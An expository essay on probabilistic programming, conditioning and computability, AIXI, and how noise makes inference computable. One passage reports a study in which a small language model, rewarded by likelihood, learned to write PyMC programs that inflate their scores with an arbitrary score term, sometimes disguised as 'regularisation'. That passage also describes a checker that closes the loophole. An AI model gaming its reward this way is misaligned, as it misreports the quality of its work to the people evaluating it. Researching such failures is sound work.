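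Some systems still compute exact answers by restricting the programs they accept. *noDice* (Gürtler and Kaminski, 2026) translates a program into a diagram of its yes-or-no choices and merges the parts that behave identically. In one example, a plane uses an unreliable sensor to track a vehicle crossing the runway. The driver's choice of speed is unknown, and the system calculates a probability of at most about 3.6% that the vehicle is still on the runway. The programs can't contain loops, continuous quantities or unbounded numbers, so the system gives up much of the generality that attracted Roy to probabilistic programs.

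### When density weighting gives the wrong answer

Saad shows that the standard use of densities can fail on very short programs. Suppose X has a standard normal distribution, and we observe X² = 4. The distribution is symmetric, so X should be 2 or −2 with probability 1/2 each.

A program that draws X and then checks whether X² is 4 almost never draws exactly 2 or −2, so every run gets a weight of zero. Using the density of X² in Bayes' rule doesn't help. At 4, this density is half the density of X at 2, so the rule assigns a "probability" of 2 to each answer, and these add up to 4 instead of 1.

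The mistake is easier to see with a narrow interval. Near X = 2, the square changes four times as fast as X, so an interval of width *w* around 4 corresponds to intervals of width *w*/4 around 2 and −2. Multiplying each 2 by this factor of 1/4 gives the correct 1/2. Users often avoid the problem by pretending they observed X² with a little noise, but Saad points out that this changes the model.

In another of Saad's examples, a program tosses a fair coin. On tails, it draws Z uniformly between 0 and 1. On heads, it sets Z to 0 or 1 with equal probability. If Z is exactly 1, the coin must have landed heads, because a uniform draw has probability zero of being exactly 1. But density weighting compares a probability of 1/2 for heads with a density of 1 for tails, and gives heads a probability of 1/3. Guess and check gets the right answer, because it keeps about a quarter of the runs and all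 of them have heads. QUERY is useful as a definition here because it exposes an error in much faster systems.

Saad proposes a version of Bayes' rule that handles both examples, and proves that weighting runs by this rule converges to the correct posterior. The work is mathematical, and Saad did not build a language that uses it. Ordinary models, such as a regression with normally distributed errors, don't have these problems.

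### Language models and probabilistic programs

Recent work has combined probabilistic programs with language models. A language model assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, so a probabilistic program can sample from it and condition the result. Staton presents an example that Alexander Lew and colleagues published in 2023. They wanted a model to continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. Guess and check would generate whole sentences and discard nearly all of them. Blocking each piece of text that breaks the rule is faster, but the model can reach the limit at "mortg" and have no good way to continue. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps several unfinished sentences and drops those that have become unlikely. One result was "it will taper, but rate hikes are still years away".

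Language models can also supply the programs. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) treats the program as the unknown. There are infinitely many candidates, so the method samples some from a language model and weights them to approximate the posterior. In *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026), a probabilistic program represents many ordinary programs that a language model might have written. A probabilistic program with *n* independent two-way choices can represent 2ⁿ ordinary ones.

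A natural way to score a program written by a machine is by the probability it gives to the data. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write PyMC programs that explain three tosses of a coin with unknown bias, and rewarded it with the logarithm of this probability. A probability can't exceed 1, so a program that assigns valid probabilities can't score above 0.

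The researchers trained the model twice, for 29 and 28 steps, with about 800 programs per step. They regularly checked a few programs by adding up the probabilities of all eight possible results, which should total 1. By step 5, both runs had produced a program that failed this check. Some programs reached the maximum score of 20, which corresponds to a "probability" of about 485 million. These programs used a PyMC feature that adds an arbitrary number to the score, sometimes under a harmless-sounding name such as "regularisation".

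Only 106 of about 34,600 working programs scored above 0, so cheating remained rare in these short runs. The instructions had also listed the feature as one the model could use. Still, 4.6% of working programs in one run and 3.6% in the other used it, while fewer than 1% of programs from untrained models contained any exploit.

QUERY doesn't have this loophole, because its model program has to generate the tosses, and the frequencies of the eight results always add up to 1. Practical languages have it because they let a program report a score without generating the data. They do this for speed, which is also why they use densities.

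Karwowski and colleagues closed this loophole by restricting the language. Programs must observe each data point exactly once, and they can't add arbitrary scores or sum densities. They proved that under these rules, the probabilities of all possible data total 1 for every program. Their checker for PyMC rejected all 20 exploits they tested, which they had picked from the highest-scoring programs. A stricter checker for Stan would accept 721 of 1,163 models published online (62%) with at most minor changes. Many of the others used priors that don't total 1, which is common in handwritten Stan models.

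## AIXI, human environments and the effect of noise

QUERY needs someone to supply a model, whereas AIXI has one built in. Marcus Hutter meant that model to cover every environment a program could describe. This contrast led Roy to say that AI has to study the particular as much as the universal.

### What AIXI computes

An agent and its environment take turns. At step *t* the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, made up of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The agent wants as much total reward as possible by its last step, *m*. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it uses a weighted mixture of candidates, which Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, write as

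$$\xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}).$$

Here ν is one candidate environment, and $\nu(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m})$ is the probability that it returns the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ if the agent takes the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. The sum covers every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. The prior weight $w_\nu$ roughly halves with each extra bit in the shortest program for ν, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. AIXI then chooses

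$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{e_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{e_{t+1}} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{e_m} (r_t + \cdots + r_m)\, \xi(e_{1:m} \,\|\, a_{1:m}).$$

The expression in brackets is the reward still to come in one possible future, and ξ weights that future by its probability. The sums average over what the environment might do, the maxima assume that the agent will choose well at each later step, and the arg max picks the action that begins the best plan. Everything that has already happened stays fixed inside ξ, so environments that predicted the past badly contribute little. This is conditioning on the history. (Other versions have no last step and give later rewards less and less weight.)

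Suppose only two environments have any weight, and one has a program two bits shorter than the other's, so their probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5. In both, the left lever gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives 0 in the simpler environment and 1 in the other. Over *m* presses, always pressing left gives a total reward of 0.5*m*. Trying the right lever once and then using the better lever gives an average total of 0.6*m* − 0.4. So AIXI tries the right lever first if it has more than four presses. It needs no added rule that rewards curiosity, because exploring gives a higher expected reward when there is enough time to use what it reveals.

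Roy told Muehlhauser that AIXI would probably predict extremely intelligent behaviour if anyone could carry out the inference and provide enough data. One can describe its kind of prior as a sampler that runs random bits as a program on a universal computer and records what it prints. But many random programs eventually stop printing, and no algorithm can always determine which ones will. The resulting prior therefore isn't a computable distribution, so AIXI's model is uncomputable even before any conditioning. Ackerman and colleagues distinguish their theorem from work on such priors for this reason.

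### How far AIXI is from an algorithm

Roy found AIXI fascinating because it is a complete proposal for AI if one ignores computation. He also found it "ultimately unsatisfying" because AIXI and its approximations take full advantage of being allowed to ignore computation.

The approximation he had in mind was probably AIXI*tl*, which Hutter designed to run on an ordinary computer (*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, 2003). It limits computing time per step to *t* and program length to *l*. Before acting, it checks every string of a fixed length as a possible proof, and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their expected reward. At each step it runs all the remaining programs within these limits and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that, measured by these estimates, no program within the same limits and with a short enough proof does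 better.

The time per step is of order $t \cdot 2^l$. A length limit of 100 bits, about a twelve-letter word, allows around 10³⁰ programs. At a billion programs a second, a single step would take about 40 trillion years, and the search for proofs beforehand typically takes much longer. Roy said that the computation required "scales exponentially in space", but strictly, the running time grows exponentially with the length of the programs, not with the memory they use. His objection doesn't depend on this distinction, and Hutter himself called the factor $2^l$ unreasonably large.

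AIXI without these limits is not computable. Leike and Hutter prove this by contradiction. If a program could carry out AIXI's policy, another program could simulate it and run an environment that gives reward 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and reward 1 at every step once the agent has done anything else. That environment would be computable, so it would have some positive weight *w* in the mixture. AIXI, following its own policy, would receive 0 every time, and the reward it expects from continuing would eventually fall below *w*. But doing something else would give reward 1 forever in this environment, so the expected reward for doing so would be at least *w*. AIXI would then have to depart from its own policy.

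A weaker requirement is that a program should keep revising its answer until it settles on the right one, even if no one can determine when it has settled. Leike and Hutter call this limit computability, and argue that an ideal agent without it would be useless as a guide to practical research. AIXI as originally defined doesn't have it, for two reasons:

- Two actions may be exactly equally good, as the levers are with four presses left. Either choice would do, but better and better approximations may never settle which to take.
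- With an infinite future, the original definition counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Offered 1 followed by the end of the world, or 0.01 followed by an eternity of nothing, such an agent takes the 0.01.

Both problems can be fixed by letting the agent take any action within a small margin of the best and by counting rewards even when the history later ends. The resulting version of AIXI is limit computable. In this it resembles conditioning, which in the worst case also requires a limit with no computable rate of convergence.

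Programmers have built rougher approximations that do run. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) reports that one of them learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. He thought this answered the complaint that the work was only theoretical. But these are small games, and in *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Hutter, still consider such algorithms impractical.

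### Why keep an ideal that nobody can build?

Hutter's main defence of AIXI is a contrast with chess. With unlimited computing power, a program could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, and real chess programs approximate that search. But unlimited computing power would not by itself be enough to work out how to drive a car, because nobody had precisely defined the right answer to that problem. AIXI is a proposed definition of the right answer, which leaves only the computational problem. Genewein and colleagues compare it with thermodynamics, which sets limits on engines but doesn't explain how to build one. They add that Hutter's theory is not the main force behind modern AI.

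This is very close to Roy's defence of QUERY as a definition, but I think one can accept QUERY and still be dissatisfied with AIXI. Guess and check can be replaced with a faster method that keeps the same model and aims at the same answer. Making AIXI practical, however, usually means deciding which environments to leave out or make less likely, and the theory gives little help with that decision. Roy raised this open question with Muehlhauser, asking which useful assumptions, perhaps unverifiable ones, would let a system represent and update its knowledge efficiently.

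Even the full theory can't avoid assumptions of this kind. The weights $w_\nu$ depend on the programming language used to measure length, and a bad choice can make the agent perform very badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes a "dogmatic prior", under which AIXI strongly believes that any departure from an arbitrary policy will bring zero reward forever. AIXI therefore never departs from that policy and never finds out that the belief is false.

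Other recent work changes the agent itself, though not in ways that make AIXI easier to compute. AIXI is modeled as separate from its environment, which can affect what it perceives but can't overwrite its policy. This separation doesn't hold for any physical computer. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a variant that predicts its own actions along with its percepts, and reports both positive and negative results. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces rewards with more general utility functions.

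### Minds and the places they make

Roy told Muehlhauser that by "the particular" he meant the way minds and their surroundings shape each other, especially through society, and not near-term or applied work. People spend most of their days in spaces people built, and they think about those days using concepts people invented. Both have to be easy for human minds to navigate, or people would stop using them.

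For example, finding a word in a thousand-word dictionary takes about ten looks if the words are in alphabetical order, and about 500 on average if they are in no order. People arranged the words that way to make them easy to find, and a system that assumes this from the start saves nearly all of the work. Roy thought that exploiting the constraints of human constructs might allow people to build more effective AIs. He added that AI researchers had not studied this coevolution much, and that the more it dominates, the more alien a purely universal AI should seem. One way to read this is that an agent that weighs worlds by program length has no special reason to divide its own world into rooms, weeks and jobs.

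*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), which appeared two months after the interview, makes a similar point about knowledge of the world in general. No agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving, but it starts with a good deal of knowledge about our environment, and nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI instead.

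Hutter's answer was to give AIXI the extra knowledge as data in its first few steps, so that it needs correspondingly less experience. This addresses the shortage of data but doesn't reduce the computation. He also conceded that a robot can't always start from nothing. A robot that works perfectly until its battery is flat has no chance to learn about recharging, so it needs some built-in abilities, as animals have reflexes.

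The success of models trained on human text is some evidence for Roy's suggestion, although this is an interpretation, since nobody trained those models to test it. People write text for other people, using concepts that people find easy to use. Genewein and colleagues describe the current approach as pretraining on large amounts of human-generated data, followed by several kinds of fine-tuning. They also argue that advances come more from better priors and shortcuts than from brute-force search, which fits what Roy said. But they suggest that pretraining can be viewed as a limited approximation to universal compression, in which case the same success supports the universal side. The role of human text may also be shrinking. Later stages of training, often on synthetic tasks, have begun to use more computing than pretraining, and high-quality text may run out later this decade. Human text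 was evidently a very good starting point, but it is less clear how much further progress depends on it.

### Conditioning on a noisy observation

Muehlhauser suggested Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine and research on assigning probabilities to logical statements as examples of work on the universal. The Gödel machine is a design for a program that rewrites itself when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Roy chose noise as his example. He and his coauthors had shown that adding noise to an observation can make conditioning computable when it otherwise isn't.

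Let U be the exact quantity and E the noise, independent of everything else in the model, so that the instrument shows X = U + E. If U equals *u*, then X equals *x* only when the noise is *x* − *u*, so the density of X at *x* given U = *u* is $p_E(x - u)$, where $p_E$ is the density of the noise.

Noise alone can supply the density that Bayes' rule needs, however strange the distribution of U is, where otherwise there may be no usable density. If $p_E$ is bounded and computable, an algorithm can use it to condition the model, just as it can with the standard families. For example, it can run the program many times and weight each run by $p_E(x - u)$, which also gives the posterior for any other unknown in the model.

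In the sampler that runs other programs, noise hides the fine strips that a late-stopping program leaves in the density. Suppose we add normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the sampler's output. The strips from a program that stops after three digits are wide enough to remain clearly visible, but if the program stops after seven, the noise blurs them until the density differs from a flat one by less than a trillionth, except near the ends of the interval. An algorithm can therefore run each program only briefly, because whether a program stops later hardly changes the answer.

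But this gives the posterior for someone who saw a blurred value instead of the exact one. Ackerman and colleagues point out that no algorithm can determine in general how little noise is enough to come within a desired distance of the noiseless posterior. If one could, it could add that little noise and compute the posterior, and so condition a model that no algorithm can condition. In the example, a program that stops after a million steps leaves strips about $2^{-1{,}000{,}000}$ wide, and the noise has to be about that small for the strips to be detectable.

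For real measurements this limit often doesn't matter, because the instrument is noisy and we want the blurred posterior. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that conditioning is fast. Ackerman and colleagues mention working backwards from the output of a one-way function, which is easy to compute and, cryptographers assume, hard to reverse. The problem has finitely many possibilities, so conditioning is computable even without noise, but it may take far too long.

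### Noise and long-run behaviour

Roy's other example came from physics-like systems that change step by step. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2018; first published in 2012) studies systems in which a rule *f* takes the current state *x* to the next state *f*(*x*), and the fraction of time such a system spends in each region in the long run.

Chaos alone needn't prevent this. A forecaster who can't say whether it will rain on a particular day next year can still give a fairly accurate distribution of temperatures for that day. Some systems pose a more serious problem because they can simulate any computer, storing its memory in the finer and finer digits of their state. Their long-run statistics can then depend on whether a program stops, in which case no algorithm can compute them.

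Noise erases the fine digits of a system's state. Braverman and colleagues prove that if each step moves the state to a random point within distance ε of where it would have gone, then for almost every ε the long-run statistics are computable. Their proof assumes that the system is computable and that its states fill a closed, bounded region of ordinary finite-dimensional space. If the noise is normally distributed and the system's rule is easy to integrate, the computation is also efficient, because the time needed for precision finer than the noise grows only as a power of the number of digits. That time still depends on the system and on ε, so the computation may be slow when the noise is very small.

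Roy concluded that many theoretical obstructions seem to "melt away" in a noisy world, or one that noise models well. Without noise, even very simple systems can have such obstructions. *How to Lose at Monte Carlo* (Rojas and Yampolsky, 2019) studies the map $f_a(x) = ax(1-x)$ on the interval from 0 to 1, a standard first example in courses on chaos. For some values of *a*, almost every starting point leads to the same long-run statistics, but no algorithm can compute those statistics, even one that can look up as many digits of *a* as it needs.

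In their construction, the state lingers near one repeating cycle, moves away, and later lingers near another for longer. By choosing *a* carefully, they control the share of time it spends near each cycle in an infinite list, and can make those shares uncomputable. The usual method for such problems is to simulate the system from random starting points. The averages converge, but no algorithm can determine how long to wait. Rojas and Yampolsky say that such values of *a* are rare for this map, but that they have reasons to expect similar behaviour to be common in more complicated families. The earlier result about noise still holds, since it concerns the noisy version of a system, but adding noise to a simulation is not a way to recover the exact statistics of a noiseless system.

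Later work measured how much computing power remains when there is noise. If a system's state is a number between 0 and 1 and noise moves it by about 0.001 at each step, the state has only about a thousand distinguishable values, so it carries about ten bits from one step to the next. A deterministic computer with ten bits of memory has 1,024 possible states and must stop or start repeating itself within 1,024 steps, so its halting problem is easy to solve.

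Braverman, Rojas and Schneider (2018), in *Tight space-noise tradeoffs in computing the ergodic measure*, proved a precise version for normally distributed noise of size ε. If the rule is itself easy to compute, an algorithm can find the long-run distribution to precision δ with memory polynomial in

$$\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log\log\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

The first term is roughly the number of bits that survive the noise, and the second is roughly the memory needed to track the current position in the digits of the answer. Making the noise a thousand times smaller adds only about ten bits to the first term. They also proved that no algorithm can use much less memory than this. The new method saves memory but may take longer to run than the earlier one.

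Braverman, Schneider and Rojas (2019), in *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems*, propose that physical systems in general are similarly limited in what they can compute, even with unlimited time, by the amount of information they can carry from one moment to the next. Theorems about noisy systems support this thesis, but it has not been proved for all of physics. It also allows for systems with unlimited memory. A computer that can keep adding storage can run any program despite noise, and so can some systems with only a few dimensions if their states can spread over an unbounded region. Predicting the long-run behavior of these systems can still be as hard as the halting problem.
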